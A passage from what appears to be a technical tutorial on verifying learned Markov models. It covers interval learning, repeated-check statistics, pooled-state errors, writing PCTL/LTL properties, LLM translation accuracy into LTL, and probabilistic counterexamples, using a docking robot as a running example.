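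*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) combines this caution with optimism. While collecting data, the program picks actions by the best values in the intervals, so it would try slowing down and soon learn more about it. The user can stop the learning at any time and get a robust policy along with that policy's worst-case performance. The method requires a known graph of possible transitions.

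They test PAC intervals and a second type, linearly updating intervals. These start almost as wide as possible and carry a weight n, as if they already rested on n observations. After N visits with k occurrences of the transition, each end of the interval moves to

(n · old value + k) / (n + N)

With their settings, n is 10 if the data agree with the current interval and 5 if they do not, so conflicting data move the interval faster. For 10 collisions in 100 approaches, the new interval is 0.091 to 0.182.

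That is not a confidence interval, because it excludes a true rate of 0.08, which could easily produce ten collisions in 100 approaches. The mismatch gets worse with more data. After a single update with 10,000 approaches, the interval would be about 0.001 wide, while chance alone moves the observed rate by up to 0.006 in either direction. The intervals converge to the true probabilities in the long run, but at any given moment they may well exclude them.

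In Suilen and colleagues' experiments on six benchmarks, including a betting game and an aircraft avoiding collisions, linearly updating intervals were the first to lead to an optimal policy. Policies based on point estimates often performed worse than their models predicted, while policies based on intervals mostly did not. When the researchers swapped the transition probabilities halfway through, only linearly updating intervals with a cap on n led to the optimal policy both before and after the change. PAC intervals are meaningless then because they assume fixed probabilities.

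The paper's formula for the PAC version is wrong because it divides the margin of error by the number of transitions, which would give larger models narrower intervals from the same data. The union bound instead divides the permitted error rate by the number of transitions, so larger models get wider intervals.

### Checking again after every batch

If the requirement is undecided, an engineer who keeps recording trips and recomputing the interval until it lies below 0.08 loses the 95% guarantee. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance. Over ten equally spaced checks on growing data, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 19%, and stopping at the first favourable interval makes it more likely that the engineer stops at a wrong one. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with unlimited checks, the usual intervals are certain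 to miss the true value at some point. They found this flaw in most earlier work on the problem, including the PAC guarantee of Suilen and colleagues.

A simple fix is to divide the permitted 5% error probability among the checks. If check number i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares add up to 1, and the tenth check may be wrong with probability 0.03%. This requires more data than necessary, because it ignores the fact that each check includes all the observations from earlier checks. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and all the intervals together contain the true value with the chosen confidence. The best confidence sequences take advantage of the overlap between checks.

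Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 MDPs and measured how many samples each needed relative to the best method for that MDP. Their strongest method needed 1.3 times as many on average. It directly bounds the average value of the successor states, which the model checker uses, instead of bounding each transition probability. The only earlier tool they considered sound needed 50 times as many samples as the best method. Much of that difference comes from the tool's crude intervals and long gaps between checks. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and better-spaced checks, the conventional procedure needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method, or four to five times as many as their strongest method.

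### Cautious monitors

A monitor that runs alongside a system can also use intervals. If the robot is near a person, the point estimate of its collision risk for the rest of the trip is 0.156, but with the interval of 0.049 to 0.176, the risk could be anywhere from 0.079 to 0.263. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, only a monitor that uses the upper end of this range would raise the alarm.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, develop such monitors for systems whose state is hidden. In their example, an aircraft approaching a runway can locate ground vehicles only with its cameras. The model is an interval hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are given as intervals and whose states produce observations with certain probabilities. From the observations so far, the monitor computes in polynomial time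 the highest risk under any chain within the intervals. If the true chain lies within the intervals, this risk is never lower than the one an ideal monitor would compute from the true probabilities.

In their tests on autonomous systems, Skurka and colleagues found these monitors safer and more accurate than classifiers trained on the same data without a model. Their guarantee depends on the true chain lying within the intervals. For any finite amount of data it may not, because they learn the intervals with an adaptation of Suilen and colleagues' linear updates, which can exclude the true values. Skurka and colleagues also assume that the states and possible transitions are known.

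### Two kinds of site in one model

Suppose half of the robot's trips are to quiet sites, where an approach ends in a collision with probability 0.02, and half are to busy sites, where the probability is 0.18. The model has no variable for the site, so approaches at both kinds of site belong to the state "near". The table shows what 1,000 trips to each kind of site would produce on average.

| | Trips | Approaches | Collisions | Risk per trip |
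|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sites | 1,000 | 658 | 13 | 0.013 |
| Busy sites | 1,000 | 595 | 107 | 0.107 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 1,253 | 120 | 0.060 |

The pooled collision rate per approach is 120/1,253, or 0.096, and the model checker computes a trip risk of 0.060. This is below the limit of 0.08, so the robot passes, although the risk at half of the sites is well above the limit.

The pooled chain is wrong about every individual site, but its figure of 0.060 is exactly the share of trips that end in a collision. This is no coincidence. Let N(i, j) be the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, and N(i) the number of departures from i. If every recorded run continues until it reaches a final state, then each arrival in any other state is followed by a departure:

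N(j) = start(j) + Σᵢ N(i, j)

where start(j) is the number of runs that begin in j. The learned probability P(i, j) is N(i, j) / N(i), so

N(j) = start(j) + Σᵢ N(i) · P(i, j)

The expected numbers of visits in the learned chain, over the same number of runs, also satisfy these equations, which have only one solution because every recorded state eventually leads to a final one. The learned chain therefore visits each state exactly as often, on average, as the recorded runs did. The expected number of runs that end in a final state f is Σᵢ N(i) · P(i, f) = Σᵢ N(i, f), which is the number of recorded runs that ended there.

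This argument does not use the Markov property. Bazille and colleagues prove the same equality for their failure property with a longer proof. The equality also explains why the AI Clinician's model reproduced the mortality in its own data. It requires plain frequencies and finished runs, so it will not hold if the frequencies are smoothed or if recordings stop halfway.

### Where the pooled model goes wrong

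The equality applies to the final outcomes of runs like those in the data, averaged over all of those runs. It does not apply to risks for particular sites or to some other figures.

Forecasts during a run can also be wrong. A robot that has passed five people safely on one trip is probably at a quiet site, and its true risk for the rest of the trip has fallen to 0.041. The pooled chain still gives 0.060, because it uses the same "clear" state regardless of what happened earlier in the trip. If a trip ends in a collision, the site is busy with probability 0.89, and the next trip there has a risk of 0.097.

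Time-bounded properties depend on how long runs stay in a state. If every trip begins with a lift ride of exactly ten steps, a chain with a single state "in lift" leaves that state with probability 0.1 per step. The average ride is still ten steps long, but the chain gives a probability of 0.27 that the ride ends within three steps and 0.12 that it lasts more than twenty. Both true probabilities are 0.

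The most serious errors arise when somebody uses the model to choose a new policy. Suppose staff at busy sites had set their robots to slow down near people, and that the collision probability there would be 0.30 at normal speed. An MDP learned from the pooled data contains 0.02 for normal speed, all of it from quiet sites, and 0.18 for low speed, all of it from busy ones. Low speed therefore appears more dangerous, and the model checker will select normal speed everywhere, with a predicted risk of 0.013 per trip. The actual risk would be 0.167 at busy sites and 0.090 overall. The same data gave the correct average of 0.060 for the recorded policy. A sepsis model can fail in the same way, because doctors base doses partly on signs of illness that the clusters may not distinguish.

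### When merging is exact

Some merging changes nothing. Consider a detailed chain and a way of dividing its states into groups, where all states in a group have the same labels. The merged model is exact if, for any two groups B and C and any two states s and s′ in B,

Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t), where both sums run over all states t in C

A grouping of states is lumpable if every state in a group has the same total probability of moving into each group. The merged model is then a Markov chain, and every PCTL or LTL formula over the labels has the same result in it as in the detailed chain. For an MDP, the condition must hold for each action.

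One state "near" is enough if the robot meets people from the left and from the right, and both kinds of approach lead to a collision with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to "clear". The two kinds of site fail the condition because their probabilities of moving to "collision" differ: 0.02 and 0.18. An engineer who knows this range but can't tell the sites apart in operation could give "near" the interval 0.02 to 0.18. The trip risk is then between 0.013 and 0.107, which correctly shows that some sites may exceed the limit. The interval for "near" describes differences between the grouped situations, so it does not shrink with more data.

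### Testing whether history matters

The detailed chain is usually unavailable, so the engineer has to look for signs of a bad grouping in the recordings. One way to test the Markov property is to split the visits to a state by some feature of the past, such as the previous state or the number of earlier approaches on the same trip, and compare how often each transition follows in each group. A chi-squared test shows whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

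Such tests can be very weak. At the robot's sites, 10.0% of first approaches end in a collision, compared with 9.3% of second approaches, because trips at busy sites are more likely to have ended before a second approach. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 27,000 approaches of each kind, while comparing quiet and busy sites directly would require about 50 approaches at each kind of site. Recording where each trip took place therefore helps much more than analyzing the sequence of states. An engineer who doesn't know which sites are busy could still calculate the collision rate at each one. If the true rate were 0.1 everywhere, the rates calculated from 100 approaches per site would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, but here it would be more than 0.08.

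The time spent in a state is another test. In a Markov chain, the number of consecutive steps in one state follows a geometric distribution. Every stay in the lift's state lasts exactly ten steps, so the standard deviation is 0, whereas a geometric distribution with a mean of ten has a standard deviation of about 9.5.

With enough data, almost every real system will fail some test of this kind, so a significant result doesn't by itself make the model useless. The engineer can split the suspect state, learn the chain again and see how far the computed probability moves. If the probability stays well below the limit in every part of the split state, the merged model was good enough for that requirement. But these tests only find differences related to something recorded. If nobody noted the site, and each site contributed a single trip, nobody could compare the sites.

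### Why a PAC bound does not cover the choice of states

The PAC results above rely on the Markov property. Bazille and colleagues assume the real system is a Markov chain whose states are known. Suilen and colleagues and Kueffner and colleagues use the property to treat every visit to a state as an independent sample from one fixed distribution. The "true value" in the guarantee is the value in that assumed chain. If one state covers approaches at both quiet and busy sites, no Markov chain on the given states behaves like the robot, and the estimates converge to a pooled rate that applies at neither kind of site.

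Bazille and colleagues' bound for a single failure property still holds when states are grouped badly, provided that the runs are independent and that future runs come from the same mixture of sites. The bound is based on the share of recorded runs that fail, which equals the probability computed from the learned chain, however the states are grouped. Their bound for all CTL formulas is not guaranteed to hold when the grouping is bad.

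In the example, the 1,253 approaches give a 95% interval of 0.080 to 0.113 for the collision probability, which contains neither 0.02 nor 0.18. The corresponding range for the trip risk is 0.051 to 0.070, so the robot now appears to meet its limit of 0.08 with confidence. A hundred times as many trips would narrow the range to between 0.059 and 0.061, but the risk at the busy sites would still be 0.107.

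## Writing properties that say what the requirement means

Checking a model with accurate labels and probabilities still gives a misleading answer if the formula does not match the requirement. The requirement "The robot must rarely endanger people" leaves open what counts as danger, where and when counting starts, how long it continues, how the robot behaves in the meantime, and how rare "rarely" is. Whoever writes the formula decides these, often without noticing.

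### Turning "rarely endanger people" into a formula

The docking robot's model has two labels that could stand for danger, "collision" and "near". With a limit of 0.08, an engineer might write any of these formulas:

| Formula | What it limits | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P<=0.08 [ F "collision" ]` | Trips that end in a collision | 0.0625 | Holds |
| `P<=0.08 [ F "near" ]` | Trips on which the robot comes near anyone | 0.4 | Fails |
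| `P>=1 [ G ("near" => P<=0.08 [ X "collision" ]) ]` | The risk of a collision in each approach | 0.1 | Fails |

Meeting a limit per trip doesn't guarantee meeting a limit per approach, or vice versa. Suppose the robot moves to a busier building, where it comes near someone with probability 0.8 at each step from "clear", but drives carefully enough that only 5% of approaches end in a collision. It now meets the limit per approach but fails the limit per trip, because its risk per trip is 0.04 / 0.24, or 0.167.

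The safety team may not have meant any of these formulas. They might think it is dangerous to drive past a person fast but harmless to do so slowly. The four-state model has no label for speed, so the engineer would have to add one and learn the model again.

The 0.0625 applies only to trips that start in "clear", so the next decision is which starting states the property should cover. PRISM can check a property in every state with `filter(forall, P<=0.08 [ F "collision" ])`, but this check fails for any robot that can collide, because the risk in the collision state is 1. The query `filter(max, P=? [ F "collision" ], "clear" | "near")` excludes that state and returns 0.156, the risk from "near".

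A time limit can also change the result. The robot collides within two steps with probability 0.04, so it would meet a limit of 0.05 over two steps but fail it over a whole trip. Step bounds count transitions in the model, which may not match any unit of time. In the orchard game, each round takes two transitions, one to roll the die and one to act on it, so `F<=20` covers only ten rounds. Volk and colleagues instead give every roll a reward of 1 and limit the total reward, as in `Pmax=? [ F{"rounds"}<=20 "PlayersWon" ]`.

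People in the building may care more about the risk per day than per trip. If the robot makes 20 independent trips a day, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.9375²⁰, or 0.72. Keeping that probability at 0.08 would require a risk per trip of about 0.004. The limit could also be set per hour of driving. A trip lasts 2.19 steps on average, so if each step takes a minute, the robot averages 1.7 collisions per hour. Waiting an extra minute after every step would halve the hourly rate without reducing the proportion of trips that end in a collision.

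If the robot can slow down near people, the engineer also has to decide which policies the requirement covers. The query `Pmin=? [ F "collision" ]` returns 0.013, which is the collision risk if the robot always slows down. If it slows down in only three encounters out of four, the risk is twice as high, and a safety report that gives 0.013 as "the robot's collision risk" understates it. Separate minimums and maximums are not enough to determine whether a single policy can meet two requirements together, but Storm has multi-objective queries for this. Volk and colleagues use one to find the maximum average game length among policies that win with probability at least 0.6.

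### Where the limit comes from

The limit of 0.08 also needs a justification. At 20 trips a day, it permits an average of 1.6 collisions a day, which is too many to call rare. If the building's managers would accept one collision a year, and the robot works 250 days a year, the limit is 1 in 5,000 trips, or 0.0002. The robot's actual risk is more than 300 times higher. To show with 95% confidence that the robot meets a limit this low, the engineer would also need more data, about 15,000 trips without a collision.

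A threshold that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues set ProbGuard's driving threshold at 0.3 to avoid false alarms, but at that setting the monitor raises no alarm when the model predicts a 69% chance of a violation. This makes 0.3 unsuitable as the threshold in a safety requirement.

### Sentence forms with ready-made formulas

Engineers do not have to write every formula from scratch. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected hundreds of specifications and found that a few sentence forms covered most of them. They call these forms specification patterns and provide a formula for each. Four common ones are:

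| Pattern | Sentence | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | `G !p` |
| Existence | p happens at some point | `F p` |
| Precedence | p does not happen before s | `!p W s` |
| Response | Whenever p happens, s follows | `G (p => F s)` |

W is the "weak until", which differs from U in that it is also true if s never happens and p never does either. Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run in which it applies. For example, "p never happens between q and r" becomes

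`G ((q & !r & F r) => (!p U r))`

which few people would get right at the first attempt.

Grunske (2008), in *Specification Patterns for Probabilistic Quality Properties*, added patterns with probability bounds. Autili, Grunske and colleagues (2015) combined the ordinary, timed and probabilistic patterns in one catalogue with a structured English grammar, so an engineer can choose a sentence and get its formula.

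With probabilities, the response pattern has two versions. "Whenever the robot is near a person, it is clear at the next step" can have the bound outside or inside:

```
P>=0.92 [ G ("near" => X "clear") ]
P>=1 [ G ("near" => P>=0.92 [ X "clear" ]) ]
```

With the bound outside, the formula requires at least 92% of trips to follow the rule throughout. It holds because 93.75% of the robot's trips do. With the bound inside, the formula requires every approach to end well with probability at least 0.92. It fails because the probability is only 0.9. A catalogue shows the engineer both versions, but the engineer still has to choose the version, the labels and the bound.

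### Constraints for a team of robots

Published constraints for learned agents mostly use the simplest patterns. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, extend Mason and colleagues' flag-collecting robot to a team of three. Their constraints are:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| All agents are caught with probability below 0.15 | `P<0.15 [ F captured_all ]` |
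| Agent 1 is caught with probability below 0.15 | `P<0.15 [ F captured_1 ]` |
| Agents 2 and 3 are each caught with probability below 0.3 | `P<0.3 [ F captured_i ]` |
| All agents reach the goal with probability at least 0.8 | `P>=0.8 [ F goal_all ]` |
| Agent 1 reaches the goal with probability at least 0.85 | `P>=0.85 [ F goal_1 ]` |
| Agents 2 and 3 each reach it with probability at least 0.8 | `P>=0.8 [ F goal_i ]` |
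| The agents collect an expected total reward of at least 7 | `R>=7 [ F end_all ]` |

The agents have separate limits because some robots may be more valuable than others. But the limit on `captured_all` is redundant if the label means that all three agents have been caught, because that requires agent 1 to have been caught, and agent 1 already has a limit of 0.15. If the label meant that at least one agent had been caught, the same formula would be the strictest safety constraint in the table. If the agents are caught independently, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.3, the probability that all three are caught is 0.0135, and the probability that at least one is caught is 0.58. The word "all" in a label therefore needs a definition as much as "near" does.

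El Mqirmi and colleagues use separate abstract models for the two kinds of constraint. They check the safety constraints on a model where agents always cross a doorway in direct view of its camera, so the detection probability is highest. For the constraints on goals and rewards, they assume that agents always use the almost hidden part of the doorway. This is safer than Mason and colleagues' single model, which used the lowest detection probability for everything. The 0.8 probability of reaching the goal is therefore a best case, and an agent that has not found the hidden parts of the doorways may fall short of it.

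They also restrict their constraints to a fragment of PCTL without X or step bounds. One action in the abstract model can stand for many steps on the detailed floor plan, so "within five steps" would mean different things in the two models.

By the usual convention, the expected reward before reaching a target is infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it. A policy under which the agents might circle forever would therefore satisfy the reward constraint `R>=7`, however few flags they collected. An engineer should first check that `P>=1 [ F end_all ]` holds.

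### A deadline as part of the state

Many safety rules have a deadline. One of ProbGuard's traffic rules requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian ahead has priority. The driving software works in cycles of 100 milliseconds, so Wang and colleagues write the rule as

`G ((green & no vehicle & no pedestrian) => F≤100 (speed > 0.5))`

To check it while the car is waiting, the monitor has to know how much of the 10 seconds is left. The states of the learned chain do not contain this information. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small automaton that counts down:

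- In "idle", the car has no duty to start. If the light is green and the way is free but the car is stationary, the automaton moves to "wait(100)".
- In "wait(i)", the automaton returns to "idle" if the car moves. Otherwise it goes to "wait(i − 1)".
- In "wait(0)", it returns to "idle" if the car moves at the next step. Otherwise it goes to "viol" and stays there.

They then combine the automaton with the learned chain to form a product, whose states are pairs such as (stationary at a green light, wait(37)). The automaton has 103 states, so a chain with 20 states gives a product with at most 2,060. The rule becomes "never reach a violation", and PRISM computes the probability of satisfying it with `P=? [ G !"viol" ]`. The result now depends on how long the car has been waiting.

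The printed automaton allows one step too many. If the way becomes free at step 0, the automaton is in "wait(100)" at step 0 and in "wait(0)" at step 100, and it still accepts a car that moves at step 101. The extra 0.1 seconds hardly matters for the traffic-light rule, but another of ProbGuard's rules requires the car to stop within two steps at a red light, and the same automaton would allow three. Starting the countdown one step lower, at 99 for the first rule and at 1 for the second, corrects this.

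The formula itself may also differ from what the traffic law intends. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car five seconds after the way became free and takes six seconds to cross. The car rightly waits, but the countdown continues and the automaton records a violation. To excuse the car, the engineer could accept either of two responses, that the car moves or that the way is no longer free:

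`G (free => F≤100 (speed > 0.5 | !free))`

When the pedestrian has gone, the automaton starts a new countdown of 10 seconds.

The automaton tracks elapsed time for the property, but the learned transition probabilities still don't depend on it. Suppose the car always takes exactly 12 seconds to start, and so breaks the rule every time. A chain learned from its drives has one state for the stationary car and leaves it with probability 1/120 per step, so it gives a probability of 1 − (119/120)¹⁰⁰, or 0.57, that the car starts within 100 steps. An engineer can avoid this error by running the automaton on the recordings first and learning separate transition probabilities for different stages of the countdown, though each stage would then have less data.

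### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

A rule of the form "whenever p, then s" is vacuously true of any run in which p never happens. Suppose the requirement is that the robot stops whenever a child is near, and none of the 30 recorded trips involved a child. In a model learned from those trips, `P=? [ G ("child" => X "stopped") ]` would be 1, even if the robot's software cannot recognise children. Smoothing would make the probability of meeting a child positive, but only by assumption.

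A simple test is to replace the response with "false" and run the query again. "Whenever there is a child, false" means the same as "there is never a child", so the new query is `P=? [ G !"child" ]`. If this also returns 1, the first result is not evidence about stopping.

Rare triggers cause a milder version of the problem. If a child appears on 2% of trips and the robot fails to stop on half of those, the rule holds with probability 0.99. The engineer should divide the probability of a violation, 0.01, by the probability that a child appears, 0.02. This gives 0.5, the probability that the robot fails to stop when a child appears.

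For simple events, Storm can compute such conditional probabilities directly. Volk and colleagues find that the players' best chance of winning the orchard game is 0.63, but only 0.32 given that the raven gets within one step of the orchard. In Storm's notation, a double bar means "given that" and a single bar means "or". For the docking robot, `P=? [ F "collision" || F "near" ]` is the probability of a collision given that the robot comes near someone, which is 0.156. `P=? [ F ("collision" | "near") ]` is the probability that the robot collides or comes near someone, which is 0.4.

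Leaving out "always" can also make a rule vacuous. The formula

`"near" => P<=0.08 [ X "collision" ]`

looks like a limit on the risk of each approach. But without a G, it applies only to the state in which the model checker evaluates it. The robot starts in "clear", where "near" is false, so the formula holds even if every approach ends in a collision.

The opposite mistake is to count an event that is already true at the start. If the robot starts its trip next to a person, `F "near"` has probability 1, and somebody might conclude that coming near people is unavoidable. (The sepsis model's figure for severe organ dysfunction has this problem.) To count only new encounters, the engineer can require a change from false to true:

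`P=? [ F (!"near" & X "near") ]`

From "near", this gives 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36.

### How well people read and write formulas

Even people with training often make these mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of students in a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. A first round with 90 students produced the questions, and three later rounds measured the errors.

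| Participants | Wrong when explaining a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Some answers counted as wrong were based on reasonable readings of the English. "Blue will turn on", for example, might mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it is off now and comes on later. In the group of 57 students, 18 of about 134 wrong formulas were based on such readings. Without them, the error rate would still be about 41%.

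The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", and in every round at least one person made it on every question. Half of the 57 students overlooked, when explaining formulas, that "a until b" requires b to happen eventually. A student who overlooks this would expect `!"near" U "docked"` to hold for a robot that avoids everyone but never reaches its dock.

Checking whether a formula is adequate appears to be harder than explaining it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 people specifications for a team in a simulated game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which is similar to LTL but has numerical conditions and time limits. Participants had to decide whether each specification guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or could not be met. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation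 of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

Siu and colleagues found that people tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. The researchers suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The 13 people who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Presenting the specification as English text or a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference.

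The game was new to everyone, and an engineer who has worked on a robot for years would probably do better. The bias towards approval is still a concern, because a review is meant to find the specifications that permit accidents. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people work actively with the specification to try to help them. They reported an average accuracy of 65%, and neither these exercises nor feedback on them made a significant difference.

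### Translation by language models

A language model can turn an English requirement into a formula in seconds, but the formula may be wrong. It may break the rules of the logic, be valid but mean something different from the requirement, or have the right structure but refer to the wrong labels.

Invalid formulas are the easiest to catch, because the model checker rejects them. The table shows how often two systems produced valid formulas and how often the formulas were logically equivalent to the expected ones. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also tested general-purpose models from 2024 with five worked examples in the prompt. *LTLGuard* (2026) helps small models with grammar rules and similar examples.

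| System | Valid | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same test | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o, same test | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| *LTLGuard* with Mistral-Nemo-12B | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| *LTLGuard* with Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 38.5% |

The two papers used different test sets, so their success rates are not comparable. Newer general-purpose models may do better. In both papers, the share of valid formulas is a poor guide to the share with the right meaning. For example, the two Mistral models wrote the same number of valid formulas, but one got the meaning right far more often.

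Automatic checks find few of the remaining errors. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, 86.2% of the outputs passed checks that they were syntactically valid, could be true of some run and could be false of another. Only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at most a third of the formulas that passed were correct. Dantas and colleagues report a similar problem with PDDL, a language for planning tasks. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations had the right meaning.

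*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Current models often translated a requirement correctly within a few attempts if it had a clear trigger, response and time frame. For one requirement, however, several models reversed the if-then. For the docking robot, this would turn "if a person is near, slow down" into "if the robot slows down, a person is near". A robot that never slows down would satisfy the reversed version. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence was a less consistent predictor, so even a short requirement may need careful checking.

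Choosing labels is a separate source of error. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) divide translation into three steps and test each one. A system first replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders, then translates the simplified sentence into LTL, and finally matches each placeholder to a label in the model. In one example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" must become `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. Existing systems did the first two steps reliably but struggled to match placeholders to labels.

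Binding is likely to be even harder for learned models, because similar labels can have different sources. The taxiing model has one variable for the aircraft's true heading, `he`, and another for the network's estimate, `he_est`. If a translation of "the aircraft must not turn too far" used the estimate, it could be correct LTL and still miss the cases in which the network is wrong.

The benchmark also has a sentence that leaves out "always". It begins "If deliver aid to the safe rescuer holds", with no word such as "whenever", but the expected formula starts with G. A literal translation would omit the G, so the requirement would apply only at the start of a run. To help with checking, English and colleagues supply two runs for each formula, one that satisfies it and one that violates it. Two runs rule out only some mistakes. For instance, the runs "clear, docked" and "clear, near, collision"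 cannot distinguish "the robot never collides" from "the robot eventually docks", because the first run satisfies both properties and the second violates both.

Scoring a translation is difficult if the labels are not fixed in advance, because a correct formula may use different names. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore has a language model judge whether an answer has the intended meaning. With a finished Markov chain, the labels are fixed, and an engineer can measure how much two candidate formulas differ. The query

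`P=? [ (F "near") & (G !"collision") ]`

gives the probability that the docking robot comes near someone without hitting anyone. On these trips, 34% of the total, "never come near anyone" and "never collide" give opposite results.

The engineer can show such a trip to the people who set the requirement and ask whether it is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates this. The user only labels example runs and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it, and the method works even with millions of candidates.

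This method suits people who can recognise bad behaviour but cannot write LTL. However, labelled runs cannot determine where a probability bound belongs or what its value should be. A limit on collisions per trip and a limit on collisions per approach both treat a collision as the bad event, so no single run can distinguish them. To set the value, the engineer has to ask directly, for example, whether one collision in every 16 trips, the docking robot's actual rate, would be acceptable.

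## Checking a verdict against the real system

A model checker evaluates a formula only on the model, so it may report a violation that never happens in the real system or miss a real danger. To check a verdict, an engineer needs something to compare with the system itself. For a reported violation, this can be the runs that cause it.

### Paths that show a violation

One run with a collision is enough to refute "the robot never collides". It is not enough to refute `P<=0.05 [ F "collision" ]`, which permits collisions as long as they are rare. Han and Katoen (2007), in *Counterexamples in probabilistic model checking*, therefore use a set of finite paths as the counterexample. Every path in the set ends in the bad event, and their total probability exceeds the limit. For the docking robot, two paths are enough:

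| Path | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| clear, near, collision | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| clear, near, clear, near, collision | 0.0144 | 0.0544 |

*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) finds such sets with shortest-path algorithms. The method gives each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest one. The two paths in the table have lengths of 3.22 and 4.24. The algorithm lists paths from shortest to longest and stops when their total probability exceeds the limit, which gives a counterexample with as few paths as possible. The survey *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) points out that model checkers do not produce these sets as a by-product,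 so the engineer has to run a separate algorithm.

The sets of paths can be too large to read. The machine that patrols a landing falls down the stairs on half of its patrols, but refuting a limit of 0.25 takes 347 paths, which differ only in how long the machine patrols before it falls. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a similar loop to question whether such a set explains anything. If the limit is strict and equals the true probability, as in `P<0.0625 [ F "collision" ]` for the robot, no finite set of paths is enough to refute it.

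A counterexample can take several shorter forms. Han and colleagues write the paths as a regular expression. For the robot, this is "clear near (clear near)\* collision", where the asterisk means "any number of times". *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) groups paths that give similar information. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) describes methods that return a fragment of the model in which the violation already occurs.

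*Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) states that, to refute a limit in an MDP, the paths must have a combined probability above that limit under a single policy. If the robot can slow down near people, the two paths in the table refute the limit of 0.05 only for a policy that keeps it at normal speed, and they are irrelevant if it always slows down.

### Telling recorded behaviour from generalisation

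In a model learned by merging states, a path may join pieces of different recordings. Suppose some trips go "lift, corridor, docked" and others go "lobby, corridor, collision". If the algorithm merges the two corridor states, the model contains the path "lift, corridor, collision", which appears in no recording and may be impossible in the real system.

Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026) check for this with MELA, which they present in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*. They applied it to two systems. One is a commercial intrusion detector from RabbitRun Technologies, which watches the traffic through a router and reports one of five states, from "Safe" to "Alert". The other is a simulated autopilot that should bring a light aircraft to a given altitude within 500 seconds.

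MELA runs the system on randomly generated inputs and records the results. A decision tree divides each numeric input into ranges that predict the system's state. For the number of network flows, the ranges are below 454, 454 to 3,500, and above. MELA then arranges the recordings in a tree, merges compatible nodes to get a state machine, and tests the machine on new recordings. If it is accurate enough, NuSMV, a model checker for systems without probabilities, checks the requirements. MELA interprets the results as follows:

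- If a requirement holds, MELA checks whether its trigger ever occurs. If not, it reports that the requirement holds vacuously.
- If a requirement fails, MELA checks it again on the unmerged tree, which contains only recorded behaviour. If it fails there too, MELA reports a violation.
- If it fails only on the merged machine, MELA attributes the failure to merging and reports the requirement as satisfied, or as vacuously satisfied if its trigger never occurs in the tree.

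The last rule is risky for safety requirements. Merging is meant to predict behaviour that the recordings lack, so some of the predicted violations may be real. Under this rule, "satisfied" means only that no recording contains a violation. An engineer should try to reproduce the predicted path on the real system before dismissing it.

Ayoughi and colleagues define accuracy as the share of recordings that a machine accepts. Seven of the nine machines for the intrusion detector reached 100% accuracy on 500 new recordings. The autopilot machines reached 100% for climbing and 86.96% for descending, but each of those tests used only six recordings. A machine that accepts all six could still be wrong on up to 39% of flights, at 95% confidence. The 86.96% also doesn't fit the definition, because it can't be a share of six recordings.

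On average, MELA's machines had 49.20% fewer states and transitions than machines built with "expertise-based" ranges, and were 41.71% more accurate. However, expertise was used only to choose the inputs for the comparison machines. Their ranges were of equal width, so the result is little evidence about ranges that an expert would draw.

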